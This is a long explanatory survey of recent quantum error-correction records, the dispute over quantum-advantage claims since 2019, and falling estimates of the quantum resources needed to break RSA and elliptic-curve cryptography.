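Machines of this type hold atoms in focused laser beams and move them around so that any two can interact. *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025) describes one with up to 448 atoms, which ran a distance-5 surface code for up to five rounds of correction. Atoms sometimes escape from their beams. The team gave the decoder a record of these losses because an error is easier to correct if its position is known. According to *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026), a review of the field, increasing the code distance to 5 reduced logical errors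 by a factor of 2.14, which is coincidentally the same as Google's factor. The review also reports work with up to 96 logical qubits at distance 4, the largest number so far on this kind of hardware.

In 2026 the company Atom Computing ran many rounds of error correction with a toric code, a surface code whose opposite edges join up, leaving no boundary. A second 2026 review, *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing*, says that the logical error rate again fell as the code grew, and that another company, QuEra, has stored logical qubits using about two physical qubits for each. It adds that running gates with error correction still needs substantial work.

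### Quantinuum's record

Quantinuum's Helios quantum computer uses 98 barium ions, which electric fields move around a trap so that any ion can be paired with any other. Its two-qubit gates fail about eight times in 10,000, according to *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026).

Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, used Helios to compute as well as to store information. Their code packs two logical qubits into 20 data qubits at distance 6. They ran random sequences of gates from the Clifford group, the set generated by the Hadamard, CNOT and quarter-turn phase gates. They corrected errors and discarded no runs, and each random two-qubit operation failed about 2.8 times in 10,000, compared with 12 in 10,000 on unencoded qubits. In a separate analysis of stored qubits,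 discarding the 0.4 percent of runs in which the decoder was least certain cut the error rate about fivefold, from 46 to about 9 per million.

A month later, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) reported the current record in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*. The color code is related to the surface code and makes Clifford gates easy. Its distance-3 version is the seven-qubit Steane code. The team stored a logical qubit for 20 cycles at a time.

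| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Errors per million cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

The suppression factor is about 12, within the range that resource estimates had assumed. At that rate of suppression, reaching an error rate of one in a trillion would take a distance-21 color code with 661 physical qubits, about a twelfth of the number implied by Google's 2024 figures. But the record is based on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be from three to nine per million.

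The team corrected the errors in each run only after the run had ended. This delay doesn't matter for storage, where correcting an error just means reinterpreting the final readout. It would matter in a general computation, which also needs a gate outside the Clifford group, usually the T gate (an eighth-turn of phase). The standard way to apply that gate uses up a specially prepared "magic state" and then takes a step that depends on the corrected result so far, so the decoder has to finish before the program can continue. Lavasani and colleagues measured decoders that appear fast enough, but they have not yet shown that magic states improve with code distance.

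The researchers tested Clifford gates at distances 3 and 5. Two logical qubits at distance 7 would have needed more ions than Helios has. The gate error rate at distance 5 was about 70 per million, roughly a thirteenth of the unencoded rate. Quantinuum's press release, reprinted in Thailand Business News as *Quantinuum Breaks Error-Correction World Record by 10x*, reports "just five errors in a million operations". In the paper, five per million is the rate for a stored qubit, and the gate error rate was about fourteen times higher. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, brought the five-per-million figure to a wider audience in November as a failure rate of 0.0005 percent.

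Per-cycle comparisons also make trapped-ion machines look better than they should. The decoders took up to half a millisecond per cycle, about ten times faster than necessary, so a cycle on Helios must take a few milliseconds. Google's chip completes thousands of cycles in that time.

### Seventy logical qubits that corrected nothing

In July 2026, IBM (2026) announced that a "new error correction method" had encoded 70 logical qubits and solved a problem beyond the reach of leading classical methods in about 15 minutes. The machine ran a circuit containing 468 T gates. But it used only 97 physical qubits, fewer than one and a half per logical qubit, which is far too few to locate and repair errors. The team instead used the extra qubits to detect errors and discarded any run in which they found one.

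Classical computers could soon simulate the first version of the experiment. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published outputs in 37 minutes on 256 graphics processors. They took advantage of the qubits' arrangement in an open chain. The revised paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), describes a version with the chain closed into a ring, using 64 logical qubits, 76 physical qubits and 314 T gates. Discarding runs reduced the effective gate error rate to 2 in 10,000, a tenth of the hardware's rate. The team kept about one run in 2,600, which left 1,389 results after 14.5 minutes.

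Detection requires exponentially more runs as programs grow, and Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that detection alone "is not scalable indefinitely". Doubling a program's length without better hardware squares the chance that no error is detected, reducing it to about one in 7 million, and collecting the same number of results would take about 26 days. At four times the original length, it would take around half a million years. Unruh had ruled out rerunning a failing program for the same reason. Error correction avoids the problem by repairing errors during the run.

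Press coverage left out both the distinction and the revision. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, December 2026) still describes 70 error-corrected logical qubits and a result that no supercomputer could check in reasonable time.

| Experiment | Error rate | Task | Errors | Runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Quantum AI, distance 7 | 1,430 per million cycles | Stored one logical qubit | Corrected | All |
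| Berthusen and colleagues | 280 per million gates | Clifford gates on two | Corrected | All |
| Lavasani and colleagues, distance 7 | 5 per million cycles | Stored one | Corrected | All |
| Lavasani and colleagues, distance 5 | 70 per million gates | Clifford gates on two | Corrected | All |
| Martiel and colleagues | 200 per million gates (effective) | General circuit on 64 | Detected only | 1 in 2,600 |

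No experiment in the table combines a general circuit, active correction and a logical error rate that falls with distance.

### What could still be hiding

The experiments refute the claim that real hardware can never get below the threshold. They also contradict Kalai's 2016 prediction that logical qubits could not be substantially more stable than raw ones, though nobody has directly tested his conjecture about entangled pairs. Their weight against an obstacle that nobody has thought of is harder to judge. Ransford, Allman and colleagues (2025) found that the error rates of the Helios machine's components predicted how well the whole machine performed. Lavasani and colleagues found that failed checks on Helios were correlated only with checks in the same or neighboring cycles. Both results suggest that no large source of error is missing from the standard account.

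Craig Gidney, who accepts the standard account, warned in a comment on Aaronson's blog that such results can't rule out a small source of unexpected error, because the expected noise "would mask the unexpected noise". He used Google's paper as his example. A source of error that ruined one cycle in a million would raise the surface code's error rate of 0.143 percent by 0.0001 percentage points, an increase 30 times smaller than the uncertainty in that measurement. The surface code could not have detected the error floor that the repetition code revealed on the earlier chip, except perhaps by making errors look slightly too bunched.

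The later Helios record limits how common an undetected error source could be, but does not rule one out. The distance-7 runs total about 600,000 cycles, and an error source that causes one failure per million cycles would have only about a 50% chance of causing a failure over those runs.

This is why Gidney set his condition for declaring victory at about one error in $10^{12}$ logical Clifford gates. At that level, ordinary failures would be so rare that unexpected ones would be obvious without statistics. He gave a probability above 90 percent that at least one group will get there before 2030. The error rate of the best gates in the table would have to fall by a factor of about 70 million. This is more plausible if the suppression factor stays at 12, because each step in code distance would then divide the error rate by 12. It would still require a machine several times larger than Helios,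 and the error rate would have to keep falling all the way to the target.

Verifying very low logical error rates could itself become a bottleneck. A single logical qubit with Google's cycle time would take 13 days to run $10^{12}$ cycles, while one on a machine as slow as Helios would take about a century. A slow machine would need thousands of logical qubits running in parallel to show such a low rate directly. Lavasani and colleagues expect researchers to turn to indirect estimates, which would lead to the kind of complicated victory that Gidney hoped to avoid.

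### Which measure to watch

For most of the field's history, the error rate of physical gates improved while the machines did nothing useful. The trapped-ion gate that Monroe and Wineland described in 1996 could run about ten times before its qubit decayed. Ion-trap groups reduced the failure rate of two-qubit gates to about 3 percent in 2003, 0.7 percent in 2008 and 0.1 percent in 2016. These improvements didn't produce a calculation that a laptop couldn't do, and people who judged the field by its calculations, including the size of the numbers it could factor, reasonably saw no progress. The error rate of the best ion gates fell below the surface code's threshold of about 1 percent in 2008, four years before Dyakonov predicted that the field would soon collapse.

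The formula explains why the two measures diverged. The physical error rate can improve steadily, but encoding a qubit helps only once that rate falls below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and the code has distance 7. As the physical error rate falls from 4 percent to 1 percent, encoding does not help, so a test of logical qubits would show only failure. Three further halvings, to an eighth of a percent, would cut the logical error rate about 4,000-fold.

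Someone who tracked gate errors would have been right about the direction of progress but could still have been badly wrong about its timing. Google's distance-7 code came sixteen years after the 0.7 percent gate. The early figure came from a single pair of ions under the best conditions, whereas error correction needs similar quality across dozens of qubits at once and good measurements in the middle of the program. Gate error rates also could not have been used to predict the particle strikes, which Google's team discovered only after it had built codes large enough to suppress the other errors.

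## The dispute over quantum advantage since 2019

In 2012 John Preskill introduced the term "quantum supremacy", now usually replaced by "quantum advantage", for a quantum device doing a task that no classical computer can feasibly do, even if the task is useless. Google claimed to have achieved this in 2019 with a noisy intermediate-scale quantum (NISQ) machine, meaning one with tens to hundreds of qubits and no full error correction. Gil Kalai had argued that no NISQ machine could do this. Better classical algorithms have since overturned Google's original comparison and several later ones, but nobody has simulated the largest experiments of the same type.

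### Random circuit sampling and its score

NISQ machines are far too noisy for Shor's algorithm, so theorists looked for the least demanding task that a classical computer still could not perform in practice. They settled on random circuit sampling. The experimenter picks a random sequence of gates and runs it thousands or millions of times on $n$ qubits that all start at 0. After each run, the experimenter measures the qubits and records the resulting string of $n$ bits. The circuit $C$ gives each string $x$ a probability $p_C(x)$, and because the amplitudes interfere, some strings are several times likelier than others. The task is to produce strings with these probabilities.

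With 53 qubits there are about $9 \times 10^{15}$ possible strings. A million samples will almost certainly contain no repeats, so nobody can check the frequencies directly. Experimenters instead check whether the machine favors the likelier strings, using the linear cross-entropy score:

$$\chi = 2^n\,\mathbb{E}_C\,\mathbb{E}_x\,p_C(x) - 1.$$

To calculate the linear cross-entropy benchmarking score, a classical computer works out how likely an error-free quantum computer would be to produce each recorded string. The experimenter averages these probabilities over all the strings and circuits, multiplies the average by the number of possible strings, and subtracts one.

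Suppose a two-qubit circuit should output 00 with probability 2/3, 01 and 10 with probability 1/6 each, and 11 never. The score is four times the average of these probabilities over the strings a machine outputs, minus 1. A perfect machine averages $(2/3)^2 + 2(1/6)^2 = 1/2$ and scores $4 \times 1/2 - 1 = 1$. A machine that outputs random bits averages 1/4 and scores 0. A machine that works perfectly once in 500 runs and outputs random bits the rest of the time scores 0.002. Distinguishing that score from 0 takes at least $1/0.002^2$, or 250,000, samples.

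### From 10,000 years to minutes

Google's 2019 circuits had 53 qubits and 20 layers of gates. About 0.6 percent of two-qubit gates and 4 percent of measurements went wrong, and the score was about 0.002. Google said its chip needed 200 seconds for a task that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. According to Yaacov's (2026) slides on the dispute, *Kalai et al (2025) Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments*, IBM replied that a better classical method would take about 2.5 days. IBM's estimate was about 1.5 million times shorter than Google's, but still a thousand times longer than the chip's run.

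The original comparison failed completely two years later, when classical computers matched the score. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026) explains that the simulations represent a circuit as a network of small tables of numbers and multiply the tables together. Removing a few gates makes the network much easier to handle but lowers the score. Google's chip had scored only 0.002, so the simulation needed only that score to match it, which took about 500 times less computation than a perfect simulation. Classical computers can now match the 2019 samples within minutes.

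By then, Google and a group at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) had moved on to larger circuits, and Quantinuum had joined them, using trapped ions.

| Experiment | Qubits | Layers | Two-qubit gate error | Matched classically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 53 | 20 | 0.6% | Yes |
| USTC, 2021 | 56 | 20 | About 0.6% | Not yet, but within reach |
| Google, 2024 | 70 | 32 | 0.4% | No |
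| USTC, 2025 | 83 | 32 | 0.4% | No |
| Quantinuum, 2025 | 56 | 20 | 0.15% | No |
| Quantinuum Helios, 2025 | 98 | 26 | 0.08% | No |

The superconducting chips scored around 0.001 and the ion traps around 0.1. A classical simulation that has to match the higher score has much less room to approximate.

### Kalai and Kindler's argument from ordinary noise

Kalai's case against NISQ machines doesn't depend on his best-known conjecture, which is about correlated errors. In 2014, he and the computer scientist Guy Kindler argued that ordinary noise, at a constant rate, removes exactly the part of boson sampling's output that is hard to simulate. Boson sampling is an experiment proposed by Scott Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov in which photons pass through a network of beam splitters and detectors record where they come out.

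The idea is easier to see with bits. One can write any probability distribution over $n$-bit strings as a sum of terms, each of which depends on whether some group of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. The degree of a term is the number of bits in its group. Suppose noise replaces each output bit with a random one with probability $\epsilon$. A term of degree $k$ survives only when the noise misses all $k$ bits, so it shrinks by a factor of

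$$(1-\epsilon)^k.$$

In a random circuit, most terms involve about half the bits. As the number of qubits grows, constant noise therefore wipes out nearly everything except the small number of terms that involve few bits, and a classical computer can handle those. For 50 qubits, only 20,876 of the roughly $10^{15}$ terms involve three bits or fewer.

But the effect of noise depends on the size of the machine. With 5 percent noise on the output bits, a typical term for 50 qubits has degree 25 and keeps 28 percent of its size, while one for 400 qubits has degree 200 and keeps less than one part in 20,000. Real devices also have noise during the circuit, which does more damage. An argument about what happens as machines grow without limit doesn't by itself show whether a machine with 50 or 100 qubits is already easy to simulate.

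Later work confirmed the asymptotic part of the argument. In 2022 Dorit Aharonov and four colleagues gave an efficient classical algorithm for a broad class of noisy random circuits with a constant error rate. Aaronson accepts that any NISQ machine eventually becomes easy to simulate as it grows, and says the field has understood since the 1990s that lasting advantage requires fault tolerance. The argument has also held up well for boson sampling, its original subject. Classical algorithms have caught up with every experiment except one from 2025, and Kalai notes that his paper with Kindler already contained a better algorithm for the noisy case. He also acknowledges that the later claims of quantum advantage take the improved classical algorithms into account.

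The experiments count against a stronger prediction by Kalai, who told Boger in an April 2026 interview that efforts to reduce noise "will hit a wall" before reaching quantum supremacy. The error rate of two-qubit gates fell from 0.6 percent in 2019 to 0.08 percent on Helios, with no sign of such a limit. Hangleiter makes a related point about the assumption of constant noise. An 83-qubit circuit with 32 layers is two and a half times as large as Google's 2019 circuit, and its score would have collapsed if error rates had stayed the same. Engineers kept the score near 0.001 by lowering the error rates. They can't do this forever without error correction, but the theorems don't rule out an advantage in the meantime.

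Kalai agrees about what is at stake. He told Boger that Google's 2019 result, "if it stands, directly refutes my conjecture", so he went on to examine whether it stands.

### The audit of Google's data

Kalai, the statistician Yosef Rinott and Tomer Shoham began studying Google's samples in 2019, and Carsten Voelkmann joined them later. They found that the samples deviated substantially from the distribution that Google's own noise model predicted. The score could still be correct, because a machine can produce the likelier strings at the right rate even if the rest of its noise doesn't follow the model.

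Kalai and his colleagues were more suspicious of how closely Google's predictions matched the measured scores. Google had predicted each circuit's score by multiplying together the success rates of all its gates and measurements. For a circuit with 53 qubits, 795 one-qubit gates and 301 two-qubit gates, the average error rates give a predicted score of about 0.0055. Google's predictions were within 10 to 15 percent of the measured scores. If the true error rates had all been 20 percent higher than estimated, the score would have been just over a third of the prediction. Such a close match requires the mistakes in the estimates to be independent and to mostly cancel out, which Kalai and his colleagues find implausible. They suspect that calibrating the chip steered it toward the expected results.

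They tried to recalculate the predictions but couldn't reproduce Google's figures. Yaacov reports discrepancies of 40 to 50 percent for circuits that divided the chip into two separate patches, and substantial differences between two sets of measurement-error data that Google had supplied. Google had not given them the error rates of individual two-qubit gates. They had to estimate these from the colors in a published figure, so some of the mismatch may come from their estimates. They also concluded that Quantinuum, USTC and a Harvard group had not released enough raw data for outsiders to check their results.

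The audit gives good reasons to release more data, but it doesn't show that the chip failed. Other researchers have since calculated the score of the 2019 samples directly, and it agrees with Google's estimate within the margin of error. The remaining concern is what Kalai calls "classical-computing interference", in which someone uses knowledge of the ideal output to choose circuits or tune the chip. This could inflate the score of a small circuit, but it is a less plausible explanation for the scores of the largest circuits, whose ideal output nobody could calculate at the time.

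As a modest test, Kalai proposes producing half a million samples from 14-layer circuits on 20 qubits, with a score above 0.2 and no such interference. He doesn't think anyone has conclusively done even this. A laptop can calculate all the roughly one million probabilities for a 20-qubit circuit, so a laboratory could settle the matter by releasing its complete records.

### "The NISQ Trap" and Aaronson's reply

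In July, Hagar (2026) argued more broadly in *The NISQ Trap* that every leading NISQ demonstration but one had failed within eighteen months. Either a classical computer had reproduced it, someone had shown that it relied on structure that makes a problem easy for classical computers, or someone had proved that classical computers can simulate experiments of its kind. He calls this a closed loop because noisy hardware can run only short or highly structured circuits, which are the ones classical algorithms handle well. One of his examples is a set of IBM experiments on a one-dimensional chain of magnetic particles, a model that Hans Bethe solved exactly in 1931.

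The mechanism is real, but the count combines three different outcomes. Reproducing an experiment on a classical computer refutes its claim of advantage, while a theorem about what happens as machines grow may not apply to the machine in question. Hagar's opening example is a classical method, found by four theorists in April 2026, for only part of an experiment in which a trapped-ion machine simulated particles called fermions. The method works when the particles don't interact. For the hardest interacting case it would need around $10^{25}$ samples, and Hagar himself writes that the experiment's central claim still stands. Even Google's 2019 experiment, the clearest case of a refuted claim, was simulated only after two years, not eighteen months.

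Aaronson replied that random circuit experiments had clearly moved beyond the reach of existing classical computers about two years earlier, unless someone finds a breakthrough algorithm. He said that simulating deep circuits on about 100 qubits, like those Google and Quantinuum had run, "still seems pretty hopeless". Hagar had relied on an October 2025 theorem about noisy random circuits, but Aaronson objected that the theorem's algorithm takes time exponential in the number of circuit layers.

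Hagar answered that Aaronson had cited an intermediate result. The main theorem gives a running time that doesn't depend on the number of layers, because noise erases the effects of the early layers. But the theorem holds only for sufficiently large machines and if certain correlations decay exponentially. Aaronson asked whether Google's and Quantinuum's machines were anywhere near that regime, given that they still produced a measurable score. Hagar called this "an open question". He was right about the theorem, but it doesn't refute the experiments unless someone shows that it applies to those machines. The two agree that scalable fault tolerance is the real goal, and that nothing learned so far rules it out.

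They also agree that sampling experiments have a serious weakness. Checking the score requires calculating the ideal probabilities, which is about as hard as faking the samples. It can be even harder, because only a forger can take advantage of a low target score. Experimenters therefore estimate scores for the largest circuits by extrapolating from smaller or simpler ones. Quantinuum also ran circuits forward and then backward and measured how often the qubits returned to their starting state. Hangleiter finds the agreement between these different methods convincing.

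The score can also mislead, because when noise is too strong it stays fairly high even if the machine's state bears almost no relation to the correct one. Google's 2019 experiment was right at the noise level where this starts, and the later ones are safely below it. Some fast classical programs exploit this gap between score and accuracy to earn a score without simulating the circuit properly. Their scores are multiplied by about $e^{-0.45}$ with each layer, which leaves less than one in a million after 32 layers, compared with around one in 1,000 for the chips. No one has proved that such programs can't improve.

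Hangleiter compares the situation to tests of Bell's inequality in the 1980s, which showed that entangled particles are correlated more strongly than any local classical theory allows. Those experiments had loopholes that took decades to close, but most physicists reasonably accepted the result long before then.

### Results that another machine could check

Newer experiments calculate a single number instead of producing samples, so a second quantum computer can repeat the calculation and compare results. Hagar's one exception is of this type. In October 2025 Google ran a circuit forward on 65 qubits, disturbed it, ran it backward, and measured how far the disturbance had spread, a quantity called an out-of-time-order correlator (OTOC). Google reported a 13,000-fold advantage over classical simulation.

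Hagar accepts that nobody has reproduced the result, but he has reservations. Google could check its values against exact answers only up to 40 qubits. Google's supplement describes an approximate classical method that would take minutes to hours per circuit on a supercomputer, compared with 2.1 hours on the chip. Google excluded that method because nobody can measure its error at 65 qubits. The figure of 13,000 applies to a classical calculation without such approximations.

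Other groups compare results from different machines. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes a 56-qubit experiment in which the company Algorithmiq got consistent results from what were effectively five quantum computers with different noise, while leading classical methods gave conflicting results. This consistency is good evidence that the results weren't caused by a fault in any one machine, but all five could share a bias from the method Algorithmiq used to correct for noise.

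Aaronson's second candidate is the two-dimensional Fermi-Hubbard model, a simplified description of electrons that hop between sites on a grid and interact when two share a site. He wrote that the best estimates for some quantities now apparently come from Quantinuum's and Google's machines. However, a commenter pointed out that the paper he linked was about the one-dimensional model on an IBM machine. Aaronson himself had said that classical computers can simulate that version fairly easily.

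### What classical algorithms took back in 2026

In May 2026 the quantum software company Q-CTRL (2026) made a much-publicized claim about the one-dimensional model, announcing a 3,000-fold speedup and "evidence of practical quantum advantage". It had simulated a chain of 60 sites on 120 qubits of an IBM machine. The simulation took 166 seconds and yielded 7,260 different quantities.

A week later, according to PostQuantum (2026), Algorithmiq reproduced the data for a single site in two and a half minutes on a MacBook Air. Q-CTRL lowered its own figure for the advantage to about 500. In June, *Pushing the Classical Frontier of 1D Fermi–Hubbard Quench Dynamics* (Rausch, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reduced the advantage to 36 with a similar simulation on graphics processors. In August, *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation...'* (Ouyang, Chi and Chan, 2026)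 eliminated the rest by showing that at most 120 graphics processors could calculate all 7,260 quantities in under 166 seconds, for about $30 of cloud computing. Much of the gain came from working along the chain instead of forward in time, which left far less entanglement to track.

Physicists have only partly overturned a claim D-Wave made in 2025. The company builds quantum annealers, in which thousands of qubits evolve together instead of going through a sequence of gates. It estimated that a supercomputer would need nearly a million years to match its largest simulations of magnetic materials. Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of 'Quantum Supremacy,' Opens New Research Directions* (2026) reports that physicists at the foundation's Flatiron Institute adapted an algorithm from the 1980s to handle problems of this type on a conventional computer. Physics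 World (2026) adds that the physicists' error was smaller than the annealer's on one type of three-dimensional lattice and about the same on another. According to Quantum Computing Report, D-Wave replied that the physicists had not reproduced all its results, which covered four arrangements of qubits.

### A moving baseline

Every claim of quantum advantage compares a measured quantum time with the time the best classical method then known would need. That classical time is only an upper limit, because someone may later find a faster method. Google's classical estimate for its 53-qubit experiment fell from 10,000 years to minutes, a factor of about a billion. But the time needed to simulate a deep random circuit roughly doubles with each extra qubit, so going from 53 qubits to 83 multiplies it by $2^{30}$, which is also about a billion. Larger experiments therefore regained the advantage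 that the original experiment had lost.

A larger quantum experiment can restore an advantage lost to a better classical method only if the computation that method needs still grows exponentially with the size of the problem. It does for random circuits at the scores achieved so far, where the known shortcuts greatly reduced the computation each simulation needs but didn't change how fast it grows. In noisy boson sampling, however, the noise can make the problem easy for a classical computer, and adding photons without reducing the noise doesn't restore the advantage. When a classical computer matches a quantum one, whether the new method stays practical on larger problems therefore matters more than how far it beat the original estimate.

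People who look only at individual results can easily misjudge the trend. When Hangleiter informally polled scientists who work on quantum computing, fewer than half thought that anyone had achieved quantum advantage. Many had dismissed the idea when classical computers matched Google's 2019 experiment, and didn't know about the larger experiments that followed.

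## Falling estimates of the machine needed to break encryption

While experimenters were lowering error rates, theorists reduced their estimates of the size of machine needed to break encryption. A resource estimate is a calculation of the qubits and time a quantum computation would need. The most closely watched estimate is for the number of physical qubits needed to factor a 2,048-bit RSA key with Shor's algorithm. It fell from about a billion in 2012 to under a million by 2025, on the same assumptions about error rates and wiring. Estimates from 2026 are far lower still, but mostly because they assume different hardware.

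### From a billion qubits to 11,000

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) collected earlier surface-code estimates. In 2010, Jones and colleagues estimated that a machine would need 620 million qubits and take about ten days. In 2012, Fowler and colleagues estimated a billion qubits for a machine that would finish in about one day. Gidney and Ekerå's own design needed 20 million qubits and eight hours. In May 2025, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a run time of less than a week. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* noted that machines with the required error rates had only about 100 to 1,000 qubits at the time.

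Some of the newest estimates are for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures Bitcoin and much web traffic, instead of RSA. Elliptic-curve cryptography is harder than RSA for ordinary computers to break, so its users settled on shorter keys of 256 bits. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, points out the irony that quantum computers will probably break the shorter keys first, because the resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mainly on key length.

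Four papers changed the estimates in 2026. In February, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) brought the estimate for breaking RSA-2048 below 100,000 superconducting qubits. At the end of March, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gave Google's estimate of under 500,000 qubits for breaking elliptic-curve encryption. The same week, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Caltech and the startup Oratomic, estimated that about 10,000 atoms could be enough to break either one. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) presented a design by the company Alice & Bob that uses cat qubits, which are superconducting circuits built so that bit flips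 are extremely rare.

| Estimate | Target | Hardware | Physical qubits | Assumed error rate | Cycle time | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, 2010 | RSA-2048 | Flat grid | 620 million | 0.1% | 0.25 µs | 10 days |
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | RSA-2048 | Flat grid | 1 billion | 0.1% | 1 µs | 1 day |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | Flat grid | 20 million | 0.1% | 1 µs | 8 hours |
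| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Flat grid | Under 1 million | 0.1% | 1 µs | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting, long-range links | Under 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 µs | About a month |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026, smallest | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | 11,033 | Just under 0.1% | 1 ms | About a century |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026, fastest | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | 102,000 | Just under 0.1% | 1 ms | 97 days |
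| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 23,000 | 0.05% phase flips, no bit flips | 1 µs | 3 days |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | Flat grid | Under 500,000 | 0.1% | 1 µs | 18 or 23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026, smallest | 256-bit curve | Neutral atoms | 9,739 | Just under 0.1% | 1 ms | About 2.5 years |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026, fastest | 256-bit curve | Neutral atoms | 26,000 | Just under 0.1% | 1 ms | 10 days |

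Even between similar rows, comparing qubit counts leaves out how long the machine must run. Twenty million qubits for eight hours comes to about 6 million qubit-days, and 900,000 qubits for five days comes to 4.5 million. The 20-fold cut in qubits between 2019 and 2025 therefore came with a much smaller cut in total computing. It was still a real advance, because the 2019 design would have needed 16 million qubits even if run over six days.

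### Where the savings came from

Most of the computation in Shor's algorithm is a long series of multiplications. The 2019 design used about 6,200 logical qubits for them, roughly three for each bit of the number to be factored. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to use fewer than one per bit. Researchers had widely assumed this was impossible because the machine would have to store numbers as long as the one being factored.

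Their method replaces one long number with many short remainders. The number 52, for example, leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 3 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, and no other number below 105 does. The machine can multiply two numbers by multiplying their remainders separately, so it can deal with one small prime at a time. In Gidney's version the primes are about 21 bits long. The machine adds the contribution of each prime to a running total and keeps only the leading 33 bits, because an approximate answer is good enough for finding the period. The computation then fits in about 1,400 logical qubits. The 2024 method would have taken 2 trillion Toffoli gates, and Gidney reduced that to 6.5 billion, about twice as many as in 2019.

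Denser storage more than halved the number of physical qubits, and the sums are simple enough to follow. Each run lasts about 12 hours, or 43 billion cycles. To get through it with a 93 percent chance of no logical error, each logical qubit can fail only about once in $10^{15}$ cycles, which takes a surface code of distance 25. Gidney allows $2(25+1)^2 = 1{,}352$ physical qubits for each patch of that code. But 1,280 of the logical qubits only hold the exponent and sit idle most of the time. In ordinary patches they would occupy

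$$1{,}280 \times 1{,}352 = 1{,}730{,}560$$

physical qubits. Gidney instead stores them in smaller patches arranged in rows and columns, with extra parity checks along each row and column to catch the errors that single patches miss. This "yoked" code needs only 430 physical qubits per logical qubit. The rest of the machine takes up 257 ordinary patches, so the total is

$$1{,}280 \times 430 + 257 \times 1{,}352 = 897{,}864.$$

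Without the yoked code it would be about 2.1 million.

Logical operations also came to require fewer resources. Every Toffoli gate consumes magic states, which the machine makes in dedicated areas called factories. The 2019 design had 28 factories of 120 patches each. Gidney's has six factories of 12 patches each because it prepares the states more efficiently. Having fewer factories is part of the reason his machine needs days instead of hours.

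Estimates fell to 100,000 qubits and below because Webster and colleagues and Cain and colleagues replaced the surface code with quantum low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block. One of the codes for atoms holds 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, not counting the extra qubits that measure the syndrome. But the logical qubits in a block share hardware, so it is hard to operate on one of them alone. Cain and colleagues move a few at a time into a smaller block, compute there, and move them back.

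AI contributed to this result. In Ostrovsky's *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'* (2026), Robert Huang of the Caltech team said that the key algorithms were at first about 1,000 times worse. He improved them with OpenEvolve, a tool that uses language models to propose and refine programs, and the team then spent months checking its output.

### A century for RSA

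The smallest atom-based machine, with 11,033 atoms, would be too slow to break RSA in practice. Each Toffoli gate takes about half a second, so the 6.5 billion required would take about 106 years. Most of that time is due to slow hardware, since the same number of cycles at one microsecond each would take 39 days. Cain and colleagues reduce the time to 97 days by using 102,000 atoms and performing over a thousand Toffoli gates in parallel, but they call these figures preliminary.

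Google's elliptic-curve design is at the other extreme. It needs 70 million Toffoli gates with 1,450 logical qubits, or 90 million with 1,200. At about 15 microseconds per gate, the calculation takes 18 or 23 minutes. Half of it doesn't depend on the key, so the machine can do that half in advance and needs only 9 or 12 minutes once the public key is revealed. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to intercept a payment before it is recorded. A machine that takes 10 days could steal only from owners whose public keys had been exposed for a long time.

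### "If you just assume better qubits"

Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs a company building atomic quantum computers, objected in TIME that many of the Caltech team's assumptions are untested. He said it is "very easy" to make the machine smaller "if you just assume better qubits."

By the rule of thumb for surface codes, a physical error rate of 0.1 percent requires distance 27, or 1,568 physical qubits per patch, to reach one logical error in $10^{15}$ cycles. Cutting the error rate to 0.01 percent reduces this to distance 13, or 392 qubits per patch, which makes the machine four times smaller without any new ideas.

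But this doesn't explain the fall from a billion to a million, because every estimate in that series assumed an error rate of 0.1 percent. That was optimistic in 2010, and the best two-qubit ion gates reached it in 2016. The objection applies better to the newest estimates, which change other assumptions. The design by Pappalardo and colleagues uses 23,000 cat qubits, each of which must go about 100 years without a bit flip. If they last only an hour, the design needs about 45,000. Webster and colleagues keep the error rate at 0.1 percent but connect each qubit to ten others, some of them far away. Babbush and colleagues reply that nobody has built such a chip, that the codes lack efficient decoders, and that half a million qubits on a flat grid would probably be easier to build. Google builds flat grids, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Aaronson raised the same worry about long-range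 connections while calling the February estimate "entirely plausible".

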